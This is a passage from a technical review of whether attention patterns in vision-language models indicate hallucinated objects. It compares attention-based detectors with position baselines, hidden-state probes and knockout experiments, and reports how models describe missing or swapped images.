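The result is unsurprising given how the two scores are computed. PAS adds up more caption tokens for a later word, and SVAR falls as those tokens take up more of the total attention. In some of LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, an object got a more doubtful SVAR score when the model mentioned it again later, although the photograph hadn't changed.

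By contrast, scores based on word probabilities either stayed the same after the deletion or indicated that the objects were more likely to be hallucinated. This is probably because an object word is less predictable without the text that led up to it.

### Replacing the photograph with a blank image

Chen and colleagues kept each caption and its labels but replaced the photograph with a plain grey image while the model processed the caption, then recomputed the detectors' scores. The grey image contains nothing that distinguishes the real stove from the invented microwave, so a detector that depends on the photograph should do no better than guessing.

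The detectors based on word probabilities fell to chance or below, as did one that applies the logit lens to the image tokens. SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on InstructBLIP, so in these models they can identify many false objects without any information about the photograph.

This is worse for a monitor than a low AUROC would be, because it makes the flag misleading. SVAR would have given "microwave" much the same score if there had been no counter, but someone who sees the flag would naturally take it to mean that the model paid little attention to the counter.

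In some models, the scores do respond to the image. SVAR performed worse without the photograph on Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, as did PAS on InternVL2. This sensitivity doesn't seem to increase steadily with newer models, because SVAR was less sensitive to the image on Qwen3.5-9B than on the older Qwen3-VL.

Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations. They classed an error as language-based if the model would still write "microwave" at the same point in the caption when given the grey image, and as image-sensitive if it would write something else. On language-based errors in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, the five detectors that use internal signals beat those that use only word probabilities by 12 to 24 points of average precision. On image-sensitive errors this advantage disappeared, and the word-probability detectors beat some of the internal ones by up to 11 points.

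So the extra access to the model's internals mainly helps detect wrongly named objects that the text would have suggested anyway. *NoLan* gives some reason to think such errors are common. LLaVA-1.5-7B's predictions with the image were closer to its language model's predictions without the image when it answered questions about objects wrongly than when it answered correctly. But mistaking a bread bin for a microwave is an image-sensitive error, and a user might detect those errors just as well from the word probabilities.

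### Asking for small objects first

If a word's position predicts its accuracy because models describe obvious things first, position should stop predicting accuracy when the order changes. Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest or hardest-to-see things first and the prominent ones afterwards. A blind user might want this order, since a small obstacle can matter more than the furniture. To keep the comparison fair, they scored only objects that the model mentioned under both prompts.

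Hallucinated objects now came much earlier. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS dropped nearly to chance and performed worse than the three detectors based on hidden states. The drop was also large on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, and smaller on the other three models.

Asking the model for the most obvious objects first had the opposite effect. It raised the position baseline's average AUROC from 79.7% to 80.9%, slightly above SVAR's 80.8%. An ordinary change in wording can therefore make an attention detector look excellent or nearly useless, even with the same model and photographs.

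### What attention adds to position

Objects365, the second collection of photographs, provides some of the best evidence that attention totals can carry information beyond a word's position. Qwen3-VL's false objects didn't reliably come late in its descriptions of these photographs, and the position baseline's AUROC was only 56.8%, not far above guessing. SVAR did too well to have been following position alone. Its AUROC was 71.5%, and its average precision was 67.7%, compared with 48.4% for position and 43.7% for guessing.

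Chen and colleagues also measured what each kind of detector adds to position. They began with position alone and added the other scores in groups, each time fitting a logistic regression on 5,000 photographs and testing it on another 5,000. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, where guessing would give 23%:

| Scores in the combined detector | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 51% |
| Adding SVAR and PAS | 53% |
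| Adding two comparisons of hidden states | 61% |
| Adding the logit lens on image tokens | 66% |
| Adding word probabilities | 71% |

The full combination raised AUROC from 83% to 89%. Most of the gain came from hidden states and word probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that SVAR and PAS provided no useful information beyond position on this model. Word probabilities were among the weakest detectors alone, but they added 5 points at the end because they catch different errors.

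Which signals helped most depended on the model. On Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, adding SVAR and PAS to position substantially improved average precision, while word probabilities added less than they did on LLaVA-1.5. All of these are open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues warn that the leading commercial systems may hallucinate at different rates.

This comparison leaves out detectors that need a trained classifier, so it doesn't cover those that read each head separately. The position-balanced test of HaloProbe is better evidence for that approach, but it doesn't show how such a detector would behave with a blank image.

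Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers compare every new detector with the position baseline and check that its scores respond to the image. The baseline takes almost no compute because it only counts tokens. Results differ so much between models and prompts that anyone using SVAR on a new VLM would have to run both checks on that model, with the kind of request its users make.

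## Can a model look at the right place and still describe it wrongly?

A detector could pass both checks that Chen and colleagues recommend and still miss many errors, because its score can depend closely on the photograph even when the description is wrong. If a model attends to the bare counter and then writes "microwave", its heat map may look just like that of a model that described the counter correctly.

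In experiments, open models often attend to the relevant region and still describe it wrongly. They tend to attend to it somewhat more when they answer correctly, but the difference is usually too small to tell whether a single answer is right.

### Wrong answers with attention on the evidence

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions for which people had drawn a box around the part of the image that holds the answer. The questions came from four collections covering text in everyday photographs, scanned documents, receipts and infographics. For each layer, the researchers averaged attention over the heads and compared attention to the patches inside the box with attention to those outside it.

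In the deeper layers, patches inside the box received much more attention than patches outside it, even when the answer was wrong. In some of these cases the model refused to answer although the evidence was there, and in others it got only part of the answer right. One model attended to the right region but made up a link between "logitech" and "nano receiver", two terms that probably often occur together in its training text.

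Liu and colleagues also measured how well attention locates the evidence. The AUROC in this table is the chance that a random patch inside the box gets more attention than a random patch outside it, averaged over the four collections. The last column uses the 10% of layers that did best on 100 labelled examples.

| Model | First half of the layers | Second half | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 68.2% | 78.0% | 83.6% |
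| LLaVA, 13B | 73.1% | 76.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 59.4% | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 51.3% | 67.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 56.5% | 65.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 55.4% | 68.1% | 81.2% |

The best layers locate the evidence fairly well in every model, but which layers are best varies between models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they were layers 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32, and in the largest Qwen model they were between layers 49 and 56 of 64. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) also found that the layers that locate objects vary between models, and that attention sinks make raw attention maps unreliable for locating objects. A reviewer who looks at an arbitrary layer may therefore see attention in the wrong place even when other layers attend to the evidence.

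If a model has located the evidence but fails to use it, making the evidence stand out should help. Liu and colleagues darkened the parts of the image that received little attention and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points in the Qwen and Gemma models. They report a larger gain of 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but this isn't evidence about that model's own attention, because extracting it took too much memory and they highlighted the images with attention from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

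The prompt may also explain part of the gain. With the highlighted images, Liu and colleagues told the models to use only words from the picture, and that instruction alone could produce more exact matches. Asking the models to focus on the visual evidence, without highlighting it, changed the Qwen and Gemma scores by less than a point.

### How much right and wrong answers differ

A model that answers wrongly can still attend to the evidence more than to the rest of the image, but less than it would when answering correctly. Liu and colleagues plot this comparison as curves across the layers and don't summarize the gap between right and wrong answers in one number. Other studies suggest that there is a gap, usually a small one.

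*Magnifying What Matters* (2026) tested models on text presented as an image. The models attended to the evidence nearly as much when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly, and the small difference was clearest in the GLM family. The paper concludes that finding the evidence is necessary for a right answer but not sufficient.

*Look at Where You Think* (2026) found a more consistent difference by choosing individual heads instead of whole layers. For each model, it took the five heads that best located objects and measured the share of their attention to the image that fell inside the evidence box. That share was higher for right answers than for wrong ones in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.040 to 0.113. In a related test on Qwen3.5-4B, attention to the evidence, measured at the end of the question, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC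 of 66%. With only 29 wrong answers in that test, the plausible range runs from 54% to 77%. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its attention to the evidence declined steadily whether the answer was right or wrong.

*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) reports the largest gap, using POPE's yes/no questions about objects. The region of the object asked about accounted for 13.1% of the attention links when the answer was right and 4.2% when it was wrong. However, these links connect image patches to each other, not the answer to the image. POPE also asks about absent objects, which have no region in the image, so errors on those questions could have lowered the 4.2% figure.

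### Extra legs and altered logos

Some of the clearest cases of a model failing to use what it has encoded come from pictures of familiar objects with one unfamiliar detail. For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures such as a puma with five legs, a bird with three legs and an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, then asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

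Five commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, which also included flags, game boards and optical illusions, they averaged 17% correct. About 76% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. On questions about animals' legs they scored 2%, while people who saw the picture for two seconds scored 94%. GPT-5, released later, scored 31% across all the tasks.

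The background contributed a good deal to these errors. Removing it raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, while telling the models to double-check their answers added less than 3 points.

Vo and colleagues also report that VLMs can attend to the correct region and still answer wrongly. Their stronger evidence comes from probes on a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained a classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals at three stages of processing, where guessing would score 50%:

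| Where the probe reads | Mammals | Plain rectangles (four or five) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the image encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Image tokens given to the language model | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a probe could still pick out most of them from the model's last layer. An image editor had added the fifth legs, so the probe might have learned to recognise traces of editing rather than the number of legs. That can't explain the result for the rectangles, which needed no such editing, but the gap between the probe and the model's answers was smaller there.

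*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5's attention formed three separate regions on a picture of three baseball players. When asked how many players there were, the model still answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. A reviewer who saw only that probability would probably trust the answer, but counting the regions on the attention map would give them reason to doubt it.

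### What the attended patches encode

Checking the content of the attended patches may therefore be more useful than measuring how much attention they get. *Same Attention, Different Truths* tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO photographs, using CHAIR to label objects as real or hallucinated. It focuses on layers 20 to 27, where object words attended most strongly to the image. In those layers, words for real and hallucinated objects attended to particular regions to a similar degree.

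The paper's method, the logit-lens consistency check, compares the word with those regions in four steps:

1. Treat a word as an object if it puts more than 0.15 of its attention on the image, on average over these layers.
2. Find the three image patches to which it attends most.
3. Use the logit lens to convert each patch's hidden state into the word it most favours.
4. Flag the object if these words aren't close enough to it in meaning.

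The attended patches yield fragments such as "suit" and "lug" when the model writes "suitcase" and a suitcase is there, but they yield something else when it writes "cell phone" while attending to a blurry patch of ground. In the kitchen example, the check would flag "microwave" if the attended patches yielded "counter". Related words can count as a match, so a patch that yields "vehicle" can support "car".

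The check reached an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for SVAR, which sums attention to the image over layers 5 to 18. About 79% of the objects the check flagged were hallucinated, and it found 80% of the hallucinated ones. The comparison included no baseline that uses only word position. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a grey image, a related detector that applies the logit lens to image tokens fell to chance or below, so detectors of this type probably depend on the photograph.

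This check tests agreement rather than truth or origin. If the model encodes a bread bin as a microwave, the attended patches may well yield "microwave", and the check would accept the false description. It should work best when the patches are ambiguous or when the model encodes them correctly but writes something else.

### Misread patches and language priors

*Same Attention, Different Truths* next examined why the model attends to these regions when it hallucinates. It covered the most attended patches in the photograph and had the model write a new description.

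Sometimes the false object disappeared from the description. The paper attributes these errors to visual uncertainty, where the model misread something unclear, such as a round, ceramic-like area that it called a bowl. In other cases the object remained in the description and attention moved to different patches. The paper attributes these errors to the language prior and gives the example of a microwave in a kitchen that has none. The logit lens showed that the newly attended patches encoded objects that were in the picture, but the model still wrote the false word. In such cases, attention may be little more than a routine step before the model writes any object word.

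In LLaVA-1.5-7B, errors from misread patches outnumbered errors from language priors by about two to one. A monitor needs different evidence for each kind. The heat map at least points a reviewer to the source of the mistake when the model misread a patch, but when the word came from the language prior, the highlighted patch had little to do with it and inspecting it reveals nothing about the cause.

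The exact ratio depends on the test. Covering a few patches leaves the stove and the sink visible, so an object that stays in the description may still depend partly on the rest of the picture. An object can also disappear because the new description happens to mention other things, even if the covered patch wasn't the cause. Chen and colleagues' test uses a grey image to remove all visual content but keeps the caption fixed, so it could classify some of the same errors differently.

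The method then used the two categories to correct captions. It kept misread patches covered, and it countered language priors by mixing the words that the attended patches favoured into the model's output. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.8% to 26.8%, and on a second benchmark the captions covered as many real objects as before. This supports treating the two kinds of error differently, but it doesn't prove that each error had the assigned cause.

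### Why some studies find more attention to real objects

Jiang and colleagues reported that real objects get more attention than hallucinated ones in the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their result concerns layers 5 to 18, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding of equal attention in layers 20 to 27.

Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from Simpson's paradox. Jiang and colleagues pooled words from all parts of the caption, and the difference largely disappeared when Zohrabi and colleagues controlled for position and repetition.

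*Same Attention, Different Truths* also averages over whole captions, so its result should be read cautiously. Real objects tend to appear earlier in a caption than hallucinated ones, when words usually attend more to the image. Equal averages could therefore hide slightly more attention to the image for hallucinated objects at any given position. Or attention in layers 20 to 27 might fall less than usual as the caption grows. Either way, the total would not be a good guide to whether an object is real.

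The studies also differ on where in the model the image matters most. Jiang and colleagues found high attention to the image from layer 5 to layer 26, whereas *Same Attention, Different Truths* found that text dominates until layer 19. Liu and colleagues could best locate the evidence in layers 14 to 19, which fall in that text-dominated stretch. This is possible because a layer can put a small share of its attention on the image and still direct that share precisely. However, Liu and colleagues studied answers to questions, while the other two studies examined captions.

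Individual heads can also behave differently for real and hallucinated objects even when the averages are equal. Jiang and colleagues' small network still detected a signal in layers 19 to 26 when given each head's share separately, although word position may have contributed to that signal too.

### Attention and hidden states as predictors

Many people take a sharply focused attention map as a sign that an answer is trustworthy. Mann and colleagues tested this assumption on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged attention over the heads and measured its sharpness by its entropy, which is low when a few patches hold most of the attention, and by the number of separate regions among the most attended patches.

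Across 3,090 questions on the presence of objects, counting, spatial relations and open-ended reasoning, the correlation between the number of regions and correctness was 0.001, with a plausible range of −0.034 to 0.036. For entropy it was −0.012. Even in the heads with the most direct effect on the output, attention features explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness.

The table compares predictors of correctness on a hard version of POPE, using AUROC.

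| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Probability of the answer | 54.1% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 78.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Probe on the best layer's hidden state | 95.6% | 73.8% | 97.1% |

Attention maps might contain useful information that their sharpness doesn't capture. To test this, Mann and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict correctness from the full attention maps of all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5. It reached an AUROC of 72.5%, so the maps do contain some information about correctness. But a person looking at the maps is unlikely to recognise that information, and there is much less of it than in a single hidden state.

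The comparison somewhat favours hidden states because it averages attention over heads, which removes what earlier detectors relied on most. Wang and colleagues' classifier, which uses each head's attention separately, did nearly as well on one model's captions as a detector that used the heads' output vectors. Mann and colleagues show convincingly that a focused heat map doesn't indicate a correct answer, but they didn't test the strongest kind of attention detector.

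The probe's score also needs caution because its test set contained only about 200 questions and the choice of layer matters greatly. A linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's last layer scored 62.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's advice to start with layer 31, the last one. Also, if a model errs more often when it answers "yes", a probe can do better than chance by reading the answer from the hidden state, without detecting anything about the picture.

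Across four benchmarks and three models, the hidden-state probe beat the answer's own probability in only 7 of 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma on a set of general questions about images, the probability scored 89.2% and the probe 79.5%. Hidden-state classifiers also lost more performance on a second collection of captions than Prabhakaran and colleagues' attention detector did. A hidden-state probe is probably the better choice for a fixed task with labelled examples, but it may not be for monitoring many kinds of description.

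### How attention can be necessary and uninformative

Attention to the image matters for these answers. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points on PaliGemma. They compared this with accuracy on the whole image, not with accuracy after masking a random 30%, so part of the loss may come from masking that much of the picture at all. Even so, it seems odd that removing the most-attended patches lowers accuracy when the attention pattern doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct.

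An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half of them with sharp attention and half with scattered attention:

| | Sharp attention | Scattered attention |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, whole image | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right answers, attended patches masked | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Masking the attended patches lowers accuracy by 10 points, so the model needed them. But the share of right answers is the same in both columns, so the correlation between attention sharpness and correctness is exactly zero. A monitor has to tell right answers from wrong ones when the model had access to those patches every time, and the masking experiment doesn't test that.

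Mann and colleagues suggest that the correlation between attention sharpness and accuracy is zero because wrong answers with focused attention offset right answers with scattered attention. In about 15% of the failures they examined, attention was tightly focused on the right object. For example, LLaVA-1.5 attended only to a chair and answered "No" when asked whether there was one. In about 22% of right answers, attention was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. But mixing question types can't fully explain the zero correlation, because sharpness also predicted accuracy no better than chance on POPE, which asks only about objects.

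What happens after the model reads a patch probably matters more. In one of their examples, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. The correct answer was yes, and the model's attention focused sharply on the dog. The logit lens showed "Yes" becoming more likely through the first ten layers, then less likely by layer 14, and the model answered "No". The attention map alone would have suggested a reliable answer, but the hidden-state probe flagged it as doubtful.

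This is more direct evidence that later processing can override the information an attention head has read. In the layers where visual information had its strongest effect on the answer, feed-forward networks accounted for 48% to 82% of the increase in the correct answer's lead, depending on the model. Attention maps don't show that part of the computation. Attention can also push the model away from what the picture shows. In layers 21 to 28 of LLaVA-1.5, the correct answer's lead fell, and attention accounted for most of the change.

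### Sharp local changes in the attention map

*When Looking Is Not Enough* finds a more useful signal in how abruptly attention changes between neighbouring patches. Its measure, Laplacian energy, compares each patch's attention weight with the weights around it. The simplest version multiplies a patch's weight by 4 and subtracts the weights of its four neighbours. If a patch and its neighbours each have weight 0.10, the result is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. If the neighbours each have weight 0.02 instead, the result is 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32. Combining these values over the image and averaging over heads gives one number per layer, which is high when attention is split into isolated peaks.

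In the paper's main example, LLaVA-1.5 is asked whether a cricket bat is under the batter's body. It wrongly answers "Yes", with a probability of 0.58. The logit lens shows "Yes" taking the lead around the layer with the highest energy, where attention to the image is greatest. In the layer with the lowest energy, "No" briefly leads before later layers reverse it.

The paper then examined wrong answers on part of MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the right answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 43% for the layer with the lowest energy. The 43% is weaker evidence of recovered information than it seems, because when the final answer to a yes/no question is wrong, any layer that favours the opposite answer is right, and choosing at random would succeed about half the time. Showing that the low-energy layer tracks the truth would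 also require knowing how often it disagrees with right answers, but the comparison covers only wrong ones.

Better evidence comes from using the energy to correct captions. The method subtracts some of the high-energy layer's word preferences from the model's final ones, and for captions it also adds some from the low-energy layer. The paper tried several ways of choosing the layers for LLaVA-1.5:

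| How the method chooses layers | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| No correction | 50.0% |
| Total attention to the image | 48.0% |
| Entropy of attention | 45.6% |
| Always layer 20 | 45.4% |
| Laplacian energy | 40.6% |

Choosing by energy worked best, and it didn't shorten the captions or reduce the number of real objects they named. Choosing by total attention was worse than always using the same layer, which fits the other evidence against totals. But energy partly depends on the total, because doubling every weight in a map doubles both.

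This is consistent with the near-zero correlations that Mann and colleagues found, because they compared the sharpness of attention across different answers, while Laplacian energy compares the layers within one answer. A monitor has to compare different answers, and *When Looking Is Not Enough* doesn't test whether high energy can separate false descriptions from true ones.

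## Does little attention to the input mean that the description is ungrounded?

A model can describe a photograph correctly while hardly attending to it, and attending to the right patches doesn't guarantee a correct description. Some ungrounded descriptions do come with low attention, including descriptions of images that nobody supplied. But attention is also low when the model has already read the image and is now working from its own text, and the attention weights at the current word look much the same in both cases.

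### Captions that continue without the image

*Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a caption that hardly depended on its photograph. After describing a dining table with a bottle on the left, a VLM added a cup on the right and a bowl near the centre, in a passage that contained hallucinations. When the researchers removed the photograph and had the model continue the description from the mention of the bottle, it again placed a cup on the right, and it put the bowl near the top centre.

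They measure this dependence as the distance between each attention head's output vector with the image and without it. Only a few heads' outputs change much. On 500 COCO photographs, the summed distance for the most sensitive heads was generally lower for hallucinated object words than for correct ones. Doubling the output of the more sensitive half of the heads in selected layers cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 49.7% to 33.3%.

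This supports the idea that many false objects come from the language prior. It gives weaker support for reading attention weights, because the measure requires a second run without the image. The comparison also pools words from all parts of the captions, so some of the difference may come from where the words appear.

### Images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which models receive no image at all. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, number plates and paintings, and sent them to commercial models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They call an answer a mirage if it neither mentions the missing image nor expresses uncertainty, and they used GPT-5 to judge the answers. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction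 to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

The answers were often very specific. With no image supplied, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. In their ordinary chat interfaces, the models noticed the missing image more often, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" made them more likely to describe a nonexistent image again.

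Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way VLMs are trained. Training penalises a model according to how improbable it found the correct answer. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, the lowest average penalty a model can reach without the image exceeds the lowest it can reach with the image by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

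where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer and I is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow, 5% are green, and the photograph always settles the colour. A model that ignores the photograph and learns these odds pays an average penalty of only 0.20, measured in natural logarithms. If half the bananas were green, it would pay 0.69. Training therefore gives a model little reason to look when the question nearly gives away the answer. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to decline.

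Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models on 1,000 questions, each shown with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. With the black and wrong images, 45.0–88.2% of responses were mirages, depending on the model. Training the models to refuse on such examples cut this to 2.9–18.1%. Mirages on black images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The trained models also sometimes refused to answer when shown the right image. One model did so 3.5–25.0% of the time across four training runs.

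### What an attention monitor could add

If no image is supplied, the input contains no image tokens, so the image's share of attention is zero. An attention monitor would catch this, but a line of code that counts the image tokens could do so before the model writes anything, with no threshold to tune. A black or grey image is nearly as easy to detect from its pixels, whereas some attention scores hardly change when a grey image replaces the photograph.

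Wrong images are harder to detect from attention, because the model has real image tokens to attend to. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) use a separate image-and-text encoder, rather than the model's internals, to check whether the image fits the question. On 19,004 samples, 14 VLMs had mirage rates of 57.3–75.0%, and withholding answers when the image failed this check reduced the rate to 7.5%. However, the check was only 83.5% accurate at sorting inputs into related, unrelated and blank.

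Checking the input doesn't help when the model receives the right image but ignores it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by asking the same question with and without the image. They labelled a response mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words. They then found pairs of wordings of the same question about the same image where only one wording led to a mirage-like response. A linear probe on the hidden states distinguished the mirage-like case from the other with 72% accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter model and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 50% for guessing.

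Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that this group mixes two failures. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it builds an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. Their labels can't show that any given answer ignored the image, because a model that uses the image may still reach the answer that the text suggested.

### Claiming to look again

Low attention was a warning sign in an experiment from *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let a model reason about a picture, replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different answer, and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning. The largest model, the 235-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when given only the new picture but 34.1% after the swap, mostly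 because it kept to its earlier reasoning.

When a user asked for the check in a separate message, accuracy recovered to 85.4%. In one layer of this model, attention to the image rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own sentence. Shi and colleagues also doubled the attention weights on image tokens in the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. This raised its accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%, so too little attention to the image was part of the cause.

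The low attention did harm because the text described a picture that was no longer there. If the original picture had stayed, the model could have answered just as well from its earlier reasoning.

### How the image gets into the text

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the image at different points while a 72-billion-parameter model worked on visual mathematics problems that it could not solve from the text alone. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but removing it halfway through lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, from 43.1% to 40.9%. The model's attention to the image also declined as it reasoned.

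Sun and colleagues call this visual forgetting and treat it as a defect. It may be a defect when the early reasoning contains a mistake that another look at the input would correct. But the loss may also be small because the model had already written down most of what it needed by the halfway point, which would be harmless.

Information also moves before the model writes a word, because the question's tokens can attend to the image tokens in front of them. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, followed this layer by layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. In each layer they averaged the hidden states of the image tokens and, separately, those of the question tokens. They then estimated how much each average reveals about the answer, and split the total into four parts:

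total = shared + only in the image tokens + only in the question tokens + only in the combination

The part found only in the image tokens peaked in the early layers and then shrank. The part found only in the question tokens rose steeply in the late layers and ended at about 82% of the total, compared with about 6% for the image-only part. Less than 2% required combining the two. The turning points were around layers 18 to 20 of 32.

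The 82% describes where the information is, not how much of the answer comes from language. By the last layer, the hidden state for the word "cups" in a question may hold the number and colour of the cups in the photograph. The estimate can't separate visual information that has moved into the question from a guess based on the question's wording. When the question tokens' attention to the image was blocked, more information stayed in the image tokens alone, especially in tasks that depend heavily on the picture. This is some evidence that visual information normally moves into the question. The estimates rest on averaged and compressed hidden states, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

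In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested directly which tokens the answer depends on. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with the same question but different answers, such as a photograph and its mirror image. They then copied the hidden states of the question's tokens from one run into the other, in all layers, and checked which image the answer matched. If it matched the image the copied states came from, information about that image had reached the answer through the question's tokens.

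| Task, on natural photographs | Answer follows the question's tokens | Answer follows the image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Position of an object in the picture | 89.9% | 10.1% |

When the model judges whether the stove is to the left of the sink, the final token position gets the answer mostly from the question's tokens. Its attention to the image could be close to zero even though the answer depends entirely on the photograph. The route can also change within a task. On simple drawings, an object's location came directly from the image tokens, and object naming depended more on the question's tokens when the model was given a list of possible answers.

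### Attention knockout

To find out when a model still needs the image, researchers can block its attention and see whether the answers get worse. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, do this in five steps:

1. Run the model normally on a set of images and record its accuracy.
2. Choose the positions to block (the question's tokens or the answer's), the layers, and the word at which the block begins.
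3. At those positions, add minus infinity to every score for an image token before the softmax. The weight on the image becomes exactly 0, and the other weights grow until they again add up to 1.
4. Keep all the keys and values that the model computed before the block, so that anything the text has already absorbed from the image remains available.
5. Let the model finish, and subtract its new accuracy from the old one. The difference is the knockout loss.

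Take the head that gave 0.67 of its attention to the bare counter, 0.09 to "describe" and 0.24 to "stove". Blocking the counter leaves exponentials of 1 and 2.72, so the weights become 0.27 for "describe" and 0.73 for "stove".

Osaka and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which counted coloured shapes in drawings and objects in real photographs. When the model gave only the final answer, blocking its view of the image during the answer caused no observed loss of accuracy, but blocking the question's tokens from the early layers onwards reduced it. For these direct answers, the model had apparently taken the necessary information from the image while processing the question.

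Step-by-step answers, by contrast, lost 24 to 28 points of accuracy on one set of drawings when the researchers blocked the image from the start of the answer. The loss was about two thirds as large when the block began after 32 tokens as when it began after the first token, and it was small when the block began after 64. The loss disappeared when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but made the model answer at once, so the instruction itself wasn't responsible. On the photographs, step-by-step answers were no more accurate than direct ones even without the block, and the block made them less accurate.

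The content of the text mattered more than the length of the answer so far. In one task, the model first had to find the quarter of a drawing that held a particular shape, then count the objects of a given colour there. Blocking the image just before the model wrote the first colour it needed lowered its score by 16.7 points. Blocking it once the text contained enough colours to determine the count did not lower the score on average. Supplying a list of the objects and their colours also protected the score, but a reply of the same length that named only the shapes did not.

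*Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same boundary in conversations. Suppose a picture shows a red mug and a clock, and the model has mentioned only the mug. If the image then becomes unavailable, the model can still answer questions about the mug, but not reliably about the clock. In 79 of 80 test images, once the model had stated a fact, it needed the image less to answer a later question about that fact. The model's attention during the first question also poorly predicted what it would need later. In one test, keeping the image regions that received the most attention worked worse than keeping random ones.

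However, the visible words don't hold all the information a model has taken from the image. Osaka and colleagues fed the model the same 64 tokens of its own earlier answer, either with or without letting the question's tokens read the image, and then blocked the image. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the question's tokens had been able to read the image, and from 80% to 66% when they hadn't. So a model's dependence on the image can vary with what its hidden states took in earlier, even when the text is identical. This is compatible with the forgotten clock, probably because the question's tokens pick up what the question asks about, and nobody had asked about the clock.

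### Swapping the image

A knockout can lower accuracy simply because the model was never run with its attention cut off before. Osaka and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the model could still attend to the image tokens, but the information in them came from a different picture. They made a copy of each drawing with some objects recoloured, so that the correct count changed, for example from one to two. Partway through an answer, they replaced the keys and values of the image tokens in every layer with those from the copy, and left everything stored for the text unchanged.

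If the model is still reading the image, its answers should move towards "two". If the swap merely disrupts the model, its errors should not tend towards any particular number. The answers did move towards the count in the copy when the swap came before the model had written the colours, but no such increase was observed when it came afterwards.

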